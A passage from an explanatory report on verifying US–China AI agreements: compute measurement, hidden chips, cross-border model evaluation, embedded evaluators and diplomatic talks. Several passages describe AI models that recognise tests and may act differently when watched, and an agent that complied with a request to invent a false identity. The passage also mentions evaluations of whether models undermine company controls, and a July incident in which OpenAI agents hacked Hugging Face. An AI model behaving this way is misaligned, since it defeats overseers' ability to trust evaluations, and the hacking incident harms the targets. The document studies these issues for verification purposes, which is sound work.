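| Energy use and the declared number format | 0.41 in a real trial, at most 1.16 | 1.1 to 3.0 × 10^25 |
| Also the true energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 | 0.9 × 10^25 |
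| Also that any hidden work is of a type already measured | 0.071 | 0.18 × 10^25 |
| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 0.15 × 10^25 |

The share can exceed 1 because hidden work in a simpler number format can run twice as fast. A verifier with only power readings and the number format might miss an entire run above the limit. If every condition were in place, the verifier could rule out such a run, at least for a single month.

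The last column is valid only if results from single chips apply to a whole data centre, which Kimpson and colleagues do not claim. Rerunning the declared work helps little unless the verifier knows how fast the chip's clock was running, and Kimpson and colleagues say no method of observing this is ready for use.

### Chips that nobody declared

All these measurements require the verifier to know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail as the compute limit falls. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Many of the other 4.5 million probably have traceable owners too, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million could remain unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where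 it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covered only 15 per cent of the chips.

Satellites are best at detecting large sites, which need conspicuous cooling equipment. The time a hidden site would need to break the limit also depends on its size. The times below assume 40 per cent utilisation and chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second.

| Chips at the site | Visible signs | Time to reach 10^25 operations |
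|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant; uses about 10 megawatts | 29 days |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled equipment like that of a hospital or hotel | 9½ months |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | About 8 years |

One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. A limit of 10^25 operations gives the verifier some protection, because sites that are hard to find would take a long time to exceed it. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would exceed a limit of 10^24 in only 29 days. However, several small sites can train one model together, and a state that actively concealed a site might hide 10,000 chips or more.

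For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make the special memory those processors need. Monitors at a few factories could therefore account for most new chips, but not for the millions already sold.

Staff may be the best source of information about hidden sites. Baker and colleagues counted the people whom developers publicly credited on well-known models and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A state hiding such a project would have to keep many people quiet. However, it could choose a small, closely watched team, and AI may reduce the number of engineers it needs. Intelligence agencies can search without the other side's permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency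 has often learned of violations from them. But other countries may find evidence from these agencies hard to check, as with the American charge about Lop Nor.

### Two pilots in 2026

Two companies are trying out some of these methods on real hardware. This account comes from the companies themselves, in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot recomputation system on a rack of H200 chips. The system uses network taps and DiFR, a method for comparing a model's outputs with those from a rerun.

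Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test bed with H100 servers inside a research cluster. An outside red team with government funding tries to defeat the system and has technical authority over the test plan. The team publishes its results, including failures. This gives the builders less control over which weaknesses become public.

The companies' account gives no error rates for either pilot and mentions no Chinese partner. The closest published figures are the power measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Kimpson, who all used an H200 that Amodo hosts. These measurements cover a single chip and do not test taps or recomputation. The field is also very small (Fist believes that fewer than 50 people work on the engineering), so the same people often propose methods and test them. For example, Kulp and Baker wrote the six-layer scheme together, and each helped write some of the power studies.

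### How long it might take

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one promising device, a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. The processor can save snapshots of the AI chip's memory or restrict which other chips it connects to. They expected most other methods to need years of research. In 2026 Amodo still listed the design of network taps among its current work.

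Egan said that protecting equipment against tampering by a sophisticated state was "well over a year away". Chips with better verification features would take longer. According to Fist, manufacturers have to settle a design about a year before production starts, and need at least another year to make enough chips to supply most of the world's compute. Even a finished design would therefore take at least two years to reach that scale. Many people at leading AI companies told Fist they expected AI systems that can improve themselves within 18 months.

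For an agreement within a year, Fist would combine the security features of existing chips with human inspections. He called a system based on those features alone "extremely brittle", because tampering with the chips could easily break it. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about early agreements, since inspectors with enough access can often replace missing technology. But recomputation depends on a computing cluster that both sides trust, which they call "a tall order".

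Some of the doubts are political. The blogger nacicankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 researchers and representatives of companies and other organisations met in Berkeley to plan verification technology. They largely agreed on a basic design that would add monitoring devices to existing data centres and use a separate cluster to check declared work. They disagreed about how much a tested system would change political leaders' decisions. Some thought it would answer the argument that a country cannot slow down because its rivals might not. Others thought that governments currently see more to gain from faster AI development, and that being able to verify an agreement would not change this.

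## Testing a rival's AI models

Checks on chips can show how much compute went into a model but not what the model can do. A government that wants to know whether a rival's model could help someone build a biological weapon has to test the model or accept someone else's test. In 1988 American and Soviet seismologists measured the same explosion at Semipalatinsk, and their results were within about 6 per cent of each other. A model evaluation also produces a number, but even friendly governments have had to work to agree on it.

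### Four claims behind a score

Suppose an agreement caps scores on a test of weapons-related skills at 30 per cent, and a Chinese developer reports that its new model scored 20 per cent. An American official who accepts the report accepts four separate claims.

| Claim | How it could be false | A similar problem in seismology |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test as described | It left out some questions or threw away bad runs | Station staff could switch wires to disguise an explosion |
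| The tested model is the one in use | The developer tested a weaker version | CORRTEX could measure declared explosions but not find secret ones |
| Another tester would get the same score | The testers use different settings | Two delegations derived different formulas from the same explosions |
| The score shows what the model can really do | The tester made too little effort, or the model behaves differently in a test | A large cavity weakens an explosion's signal |

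Observers and complete logs could settle the first claim. A verifier could check the second with the methods for proving which model runs on a chip. A mismatch can also happen by accident. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide by an international network of government institutes, warns that a company hosting a model may compress it or configure it wrongly. The overall score may not reveal the fault, so the guide advises testers to compare their early results with published ones.

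### Joint tests by friendly governments

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists its ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test models rather than to judge particular ones.

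| | First exercise | Second exercise | Third exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results published | November 2024 | February 2025 | January 2026 |
| Participants | United States, Britain, Singapore | All members except the United States | All members except the United States |
| Subject | One model's maths, reading and language skills | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages | Agents' safety in nine languages, and their hacking skills |

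In the first exercise, the three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights are public. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that, on a set of school maths problems, Singapore's first score was 89.9 per cent and the American score was 96.4, although both teams had given the model the same eight worked examples. The American margin of error was half a point, so chance could not explain the gap.

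The teams exchanged code and logs and went through the model's answers together. They found that their programs picked out the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, while Britain's was 94.8.

The teams got different scores on a reading test because they had put in different amounts of effort. The model scored 73.3 in the British test, 77.5 in the Singaporean and 82.7 in the American. The Americans had spent extra time refining their instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the other two teams gave it basic instructions. None of these scores is wrong, but the model would have exceeded a treaty limit of 80 only in the American laboratory.

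*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the second exercise. The Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists the participants, which do not include the United States. But the United States remained active in the network, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) hosted a meeting of members in San Diego in December 2025.

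The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants gave two models 156 tasks in each language, some plainly criminal and others harmless but with a trap. One model handled 33 to 57 per cent of them safely, depending on the language, and the other 14 to 35 per cent. Two other models graded the results and disagreed with human graders on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the grading model and the language. The grading models were usually more lenient. A treaty that relied on automatic grading would therefore have to calibrate the grader as well.

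British, Australian and EU testers also ran two models on 119 hacking tasks and changed one setting at a time.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Twice as much text per attempt | Almost no extra successes |
| Different instructions to the agent | No significant effect overall |
| Removing one software tool | Slightly lower scores; agents mostly found ways around the loss |
| More randomness in the model's choices | On the easier set of tasks, one model's average score fell by about 39 per cent; the other was hardly affected |

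Faults in the test also affected the scores. Signs of a faulty test environment, such as missing files, appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 40 per cent of the other's. One task named a file that did not exist, and this error caused four failures in ten attempts. The models could still have solved these tasks by other means, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were. The published findings also contain a mistake. The detailed results show that randomness hurt model E, but the list of key findings says it hurt model F.

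The exercises show that testers can make scores repeatable if they share their code, questions and logs. But no participant had much to lose from a high or low score, and the most detailed comparisons used public questions and models with public weights. The exercises did not test whether rivals would cooperate as openly when a result could put one of them in breach of a treaty.

### Testing a foreign model without permission

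When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can test it. CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models this way. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. CAISI then tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that November, and called it the most capable Chinese model at its release. In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

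Britain joined the United States in testing Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release and four days before the deadline for publishing its weights. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests.

In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The most serious result was for a model to run code of its own choosing. Kimi K3 never managed this, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. In another test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.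 With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

CAISI combines such results on a logarithmic scale, much as seismologists do with magnitude. A model 400 points above another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so if the lower model solves it half the time, the higher one will solve it about 91 per cent of the time. The margin of error was wider for Kimi K3 than for the other models because CAISI placed it on the scale using the browser test alone.

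Testing a published model, like recording a foreign explosion from abroad, does not require the other side's permission, and third countries can check the result. Testers can also repeat a model test as often as they like, while an explosion happens only once. But seismometers can pick up a nuclear test that a government wants to keep secret, whereas testing published models would miss a stronger, unpublished one in use inside the company or the army.

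Chinese testers can examine American models with public weights, such as Llama 3.1, in the same way. But the strongest American models are closed, so outsiders can normally use them only through the developer's own service. For the comparison with Kimi K3, the American and British institutes tested closed American models with some safeguards switched off, which required the developers' cooperation. So Chinese testers could repeat the browser test on Kimi K3, but they couldn't test the American models under the same conditions.

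The testers also have their own interests. CAISI (2026) said in February that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network while promoting sound measurement. Some of the tests behind its ratings are private, as the American formula for Soviet yields was in the 1980s. The ratings may still be right, but a Chinese official would have little reason to accept them without repeating the work.

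### Effort and tools

A high score shows that a model can do something, provided it did not cheat, but a low score may only show that the tester gave up too early. Many agreements would limit dangerous skills, so the developer would want a low score and have little reason to try hard.

The number of attempts a model gets can change a test's result. A model with a 10 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). In the network's third exercise, the same model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about half the tasks in the easier hacking set. Parties to an agreement would therefore have to specify whether one success is enough or whether the average counts. The right amount of computing also depends on the test. Going beyond 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt hardly helped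 the models in the third exercise, while the test involving an attack on the simulated network allowed 100 million.

The usual response is to agree on a protocol in advance. NAAIMES recommends preregistration, in which testers write down and approve their methods before they start work on the model. They then refine their instructions on one set of questions and report the score on another, unseen set. Its guide suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80 per cent of the questions for refinement and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score. With 200 questions, that might leave 50 for the final test. If a model answered half of those correctly, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so two governments that wanted a precise limit would need many more questions.

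Keeping questions private also prevents developers from training a model on the answers. But a developer that runs the test on its own computers can record the questions, which would then be unsafe to use again.

Rivals could agree on a protocol that lets the verifier's experts write the instructions and choose the tools, because those experts have the strongest motive to find a dangerous skill. The developer would then need protection against unfair tests. The two sides could first try the protocol on an older model with public weights, as the network's members did with Llama, and see whether their scores matched.

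### When a model recognises a test

Measuring an explosion does not change how much energy it releases. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives another example from nuclear arms control. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Experts can check such measurements independently against an objective standard, and Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance.

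A model may behave differently if something in its input suggests a test. In the third exercise, one agent was asked to invent a false identity and apply for an American social security number. It did so, but wrote that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. The testers found at least seven cases in English where an agent appeared to recognise the simulation, two from one model and five from the other. The testers cannot tell from the exercise whether such an agent would refuse or comply with the same request in real life.

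Testers can make their tools and tasks more realistic and search the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised a test. But NAAIMES warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem. Researchers can also examine a model's internal workings, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods do not yet provide evidence that all experts would accept.

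Decoupling once posed a similar problem for seismologists, who dealt with it partly by working out the largest factor by which a cavity could weaken an explosion's seismic signal. A verifier can use that factor to calculate the largest test that could have produced a given weak signal. AI testers have no such factor, so they cannot say how much more a model with a low score might be able to do outside the test.

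### Tests that are themselves secret

To test whether a model could help build a weapon, experts must write questions about the hard parts of building one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that joint work on tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear skills could leak national security information to a rival. The questions might show each side which steps the other considers difficult. The paper judges verification methods and shared protocols to be safer subjects for joint research.

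Even within the network, members do not share everything. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold data on weapons and hacking, as well as details of how testers got past safeguards.

Rivals could run such tests in a secure room, with neither side handing over its secrets:

1. Both sides agree on the subjects, the settings, the number of attempts and the result that they will release.
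2. The developer brings the model's weights, and the verifier brings the questions. They load both onto a computer with no outside connection.
3. The computer calculates a hash of the weights, which the verifier can compare with that of the model in use.
4. The verifier's experts refine their instructions on practice questions.
5. The computer runs the held-back questions and releases only the agreed result.
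6. Both sides watch as staff destroy the storage drives.

The rules of the 1988 experiment in Nevada likewise let Soviet specialists measure a bomb without learning how it worked. But a secure room for AI would need a computer that both sides trust, and how to provide one is an unsolved problem for recomputation too. Bucknall and colleagues point out that one side could hide a back door in equipment that rivals build together.

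Secrecy would also make mistakes harder to find. In 2024 the three institutes resolved the gap in their maths scores by reading one another's code and the model's answers. If only a score leaves the room, the developer cannot discover that a question contained the wrong file name. Governments could let a few people from each side read the full record inside the room, though this would reveal some of the questions to them.

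### Evaluators inside AI companies

Two recent programmes show that arranging access is hard even when the developer and the evaluator are on good terms. Outside evaluators had often received only a finished model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), a post by the AI safety lab Apollo Research, argues that this is too late because a model may cause harm inside the company long before release, much of the risk depends on the company's own controls, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

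| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 | 13 November 2026 |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | The company's risk assessments | Whether models try to undermine the company's controls over them | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
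| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within an agreed scope | On site, to internal evaluations |

METR is an American nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It therefore lets outsiders see this information and publish their conclusions. The evaluators should not own shares in the company. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can remove confidential details.

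The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

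These terms left METR free to disagree with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but says those models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Readers can see this disagreement, but not all the evidence that would help them decide who was right.

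OpenAI admitted four organisations for embedded assessments: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for a secure workspace, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work was an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out in advance what Transluce planned to assess and publish, and the conditions its staff would work under.

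Critics said the pilot fell short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found it much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot fell short.

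Redaction would have a different effect between rival states. METR's staff saw the sensitive evidence, and Anthropic removed it only from the public version. If the evaluators worked for a rival government, a company that feared helping competitors would have to withhold the evidence from them too. Such evaluators would be fully independent of the company but might see too little to judge its models.

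A third party might be able to test the models instead. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so two competitors can admit the same evaluator. But both are American companies and can enforce confidentiality agreements in the same courts. The United States and China would need an evaluator that neither suspected of passing secrets to the other. NAAIMES is poorly suited to that role because the United States is a member and China is not.

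## American and Chinese work on AI verification

China is not part of the network of government institutes that jointly tests AI models, so American and Chinese experts have to work together outside it. They write papers and hold unofficial talks, and since September 2026 they have been able to contribute to an official dialogue between their governments. None of this has yet led American and Chinese teams to test a verification method together on the same computers.

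### A paper by authors from both countries

The most direct joint work is the paper by Shih and colleagues, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, five days after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. The forum also runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Western and Chinese scientists. The paper's twelve authors argue that verification would make each country more confident that the other was keeping shared safety commitments, so the two could cooperate on more cross-border risks.

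A 2025 paper by Bucknall and colleagues describes two precedents in which rivals shared some things and withheld others. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. The Open Skies Treaty allows members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, but only with agreed sensors of a fixed resolution. The country being overflown can inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

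Shih and colleagues then discuss three approaches to checking claims about AI: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Most of the methods already described fit roughly into one of these categories. Inspectors and evaluators inside companies provide oversight. Hashes, signed records and recomputation provide proof about a declared computation. Power sensors, network taps and chip tracking monitor infrastructure.

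The paper calls the approaches complementary, and the methods do cover one another's gaps. For example, a proof about declared work doesn't show what else the chips did, but a power sensor can help detect undeclared work.

Cryptographic proof has supporters in both countries. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published on the website of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, applies the idea to a treaty. One government would run agreed software on its private data and show only the result. The other could be certain that the right software had processed the right data. But such a proof covers only the data that go into it, so it would not reveal chips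 that a government had left off its list.

Shih and colleagues are cautious about research that both sides can trust. They say that the methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing, as well as work with public authorities and industry. Researchers would need those partners to test a monitoring method at full scale, because they do not control large data centres. The paper is preparatory work for joint verification research and does not report any measurements.

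### Unofficial talks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are Track II meetings, the diplomatic term for talks between private experts rather than official negotiators. Participants issue consensus statements, and at a meeting in Venice they named methods for verifying claims about AI systems as a possible area of cooperation.

According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers collaborate with each other more than researchers from any other two countries do. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the Americans' most frequent foreign partner, though Americans write most of their AI safety papers without foreign co-authors. Both countries contributed to the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* in 2024, which reviewed existing research.

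The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, suggests that officials exchange information about emerging threats and ways to detect dangerous AI capabilities, while Track II meetings handle less sensitive subjects. Research on a power sensor could probably begin in Track II, since American researchers have already published their results, but research on a test for knowledge of biological weapons could not.

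### The official dialogue

The United States and China first discussed AI at a summit in 2023. Their officials met in Geneva to discuss it in May 2024, and that November both leaders agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed building on this with official talks about military AI. The paper is on the website of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

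Trump and Xi discussed an AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). After meeting Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue was now established and that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two teams had discussed AI during trade consultations.

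After a summit in Washington that week, both governments said they would set up the incident channel and hold a session of the dialogue in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The channel might cover incidents like the one in July, when a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel does not require strategic trust, because the two countries only have to accept that they share vulnerabilities. Sun expects it to need named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents. As of mid-November, the governments had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Earlier hotlines have not always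 worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake.

The channel could prevent misunderstandings, but neither government could use it to discover an incident that the other chose not to report.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and discuss how to keep human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. A promise like this would be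 very hard to verify, because an officer can approve a computer's recommendation without examining it.

Accounts of the meeting differ in emphasis. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported agreement on basic limits for AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on safety. Public reports do not make clear whether officials also held the separate November session, which was still due as of 17 November, two days before the leaders met.

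Neither government has publicly listed verification research as a subject for the dialogue. The exchange on testing models comes closest, but comparing test practices does not let either side check the other's results.

Pressure to add verification has come mainly from the American AI industry and from research groups. On 28 July 2026, staff of the leading AI companies sent the US government a letter asking it to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Institute for Progress (IFP) counts more than 1,300 signatories. Amodo, which builds verification hardware and so has a commercial interest in the request, equates these tools with verification technology. The letter was addressed only to the US government and did not set up any joint research. IFP wants the US government to prepare verification measures with China through the official dialogue, and wants countries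 with national AI institutes to develop the technical capacity together.

An agreement without verification tools could be expensive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a blog post whose author claims no expertise, argues that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification tools would then let the data centres reopen for permitted work.

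### Four risks in four research areas

Governments and universities have general rules for research with foreign partners, but few deal with a particular technology. Bucknall and colleagues therefore set out four ways joint research on AI safety could harm a country. It could make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than the country itself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage. They examine four research areas for these risks.

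| Research area | More capable AI everywhere | Advantage to the rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Unlikely, though some mathematical methods could reveal new properties of a model | Small if the work covers only facts both sides know | Possible, as inspectors or designers may learn about a rival's hardware | Possible through a hidden back door |
| Shared protocols, such as rules for reporting incidents | Very unlikely, because they codify existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | Little, though states may bend standards to favour their own companies |
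| Shared infrastructure, such as a research computer | Possible, because the same tools can help build stronger models | Limited, because both sides have access and can see misuse | Possible if it builds on national systems | High, through misuse or tampering |
| Model evaluations | Unlikely directly, though developers may use a test as a target | Possible, because ways of getting the best from a model also improve it | High for hacking and weapons, low for bias | Low for shared questions, higher for joint tests of private models |

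The paper favours verification because verification mostly strengthens a claim somebody has already made, while an evaluation uncovers something new. For example, a developer might declare that it trained a model on a certain dataset. A verifier who confirms this learns that the declaration is true, but an evaluator who tries to discover what data went into the model may learn something the developer wanted to keep secret.

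Evaluators also need methods that bring out a model's full ability. A few years ago, researchers found that telling a model to think step by step greatly improved its performance on many tasks. Some developers later built the instruction into their models. An evaluator who shared a similar method today would be helping a competitor improve its product.

The Carnegie Endowment nevertheless considers sharing approaches to testing for dangerous capabilities one of the most valuable things the two countries could do. Both views can be right, because Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of cooperation without considering its benefits. The official dialogue may also avoid the worst risks, since exchanging general test practices is closer to writing shared protocols than to running evaluations together.

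The ratings are judgements, and much depends on the details of a project. Within verification, designing a security feature for a chip would require deep knowledge of the chip, which a company or government may refuse to share. Designing a power sensor or network tap would require much less knowledge because these devices sit outside the chip, so they look like a better subject for a first project.

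### Planted weaknesses

In joint work on verification, one side could build a back door, a hidden flaw known only to its maker, into the monitoring equipment and use it to fake compliance. For instance, a tampered power sensor might report that a chip is idle whenever the sensor receives a secret signal. Bucknall and colleagues propose developing the whole system in the open, with published code and large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. This would make back doors harder to hide because more people would examine the code.

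Openness is easier with software than with hardware, because a published hardware design does not show that the factory followed it. The two countries could order a batch of identical sensors and let each side pick some at random to take apart. If one sensor in a batch of ten had a back door and inspectors dismantled five, they would have an even chance of picking that sensor. If all ten had the back door, any sensor they dismantled would contain it, but they would still have to recognise it.

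*If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, calls mutually trusted chips a likely "non-starter" because each side would fear that the other's spy agency had altered the design. It proposes physical inspection, which adversaries can accept, and optical splitters wherever the two sides need to share data. A splitter copies the traffic in a cable by sending part of the light down a second path. It needs no processor or software, so there are far fewer places to hide a back door.

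### Export controls and travel

Scientists who want to work with a rival country's institutions face several legal checks. Bucknall and colleagues explain that national guidelines ask academics to consider whether others could misuse the results and whether a partner has military links. Academics may also have to check the partner against sanctions lists and consult the Commerce Control List, the American register of goods and software subject to export controls. The register includes encryption software, which many verification methods use. Companies that form joint ventures also face foreign investment reviews.

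Advanced chips are the hardest item to share. The United States restricts their sale to China to protect its lead in AI, and it tightened the restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new limits to test US-Chinese relations. In a joint project, each side could use chips it already owned, but measuring devices might still need licences, as the NRDC's seismic equipment did in 1986.

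Travel is also a problem, because China's detention of seismologist Youlin Chen gives American specialists in equally sensitive fields good reason to avoid traveling there. Teams could meet in third countries and exchange recordings online, but someone still has to install the sensors and make sure nobody moves them.

### Helping a competitor

Many people in both countries see cooperation as a concession to the other side. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output, a practice called distillation. China called the accusation groundless. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in AI development but added that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger". Chinese officials object to measures that could stop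 their country from catching up.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) concludes that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib thinks the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries. When asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*).

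Salib's objection is about the terms of an agreement, and a joint study of sensors would not commit either government to any. Vance's worry is a reason to do the research, since his government would use verification to find out whether China had paused.

The research could still help a competitor. A spy might also use a method that identifies what a chip is computing from its power supply, and a party that wanted to cheat could use published error rates to work out how much it could hide. The first risk is small for methods that researchers have already published. The second is harder to avoid, because a government cannot judge whether a monitoring system is adequate without knowing how much it misses.

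### A first joint trial: an illustration

The following trial is an illustration, and neither government has proposed it. Each side would set up 64 AI chips on its own territory and run computing jobs whose size it knew but did not disclose. Both sides would estimate the number of operations in each job. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, a job of 10^20 operations would take the 64 chips about 65 minutes. A job of that size is a hundred-thousandth of the 10^25-operation limit in the earlier example, so neither side would be helping the other to train a powerful model.

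1. The two sides agree on the rules before they measure anything. They define an operation, choose the instruments, decide which readings an analyst may discard and promise to publish failures. In 1959 the delegations argued about magnitude scales and unreliable stations when they already knew which answer suited their governments.
2. Each side hosts half the jobs on its own chips, perhaps Nvidia's in the United States and Huawei's in China. The Nevada formula did not work for Kazakhstan, and the same power reading may likewise mean different amounts of work on different chips, so each type needs its own calibration.
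3. A small group on the host's side calculates the size of each job from its code and seals the answer, without telling the host's own measuring team. The jobs use public models and data, so anyone can rerun them later. In 1960 an American expert dismissed the Soviet results from a large TNT explosion because they came without confirming details.
4. The host mixes in difficult cases, such as idle chips, ordinary inference and training disguised as inference. Seismologists had to try out decoupling with real explosions before they knew how well it worked.
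5. Teams from both countries measure every job with their own sensors, which the host may inspect first, and exchange their raw recordings. Both sides measured the 1988 explosions in this way, and the raw waveforms exchanged in 1991 revealed signals that the reporting countries had missed.
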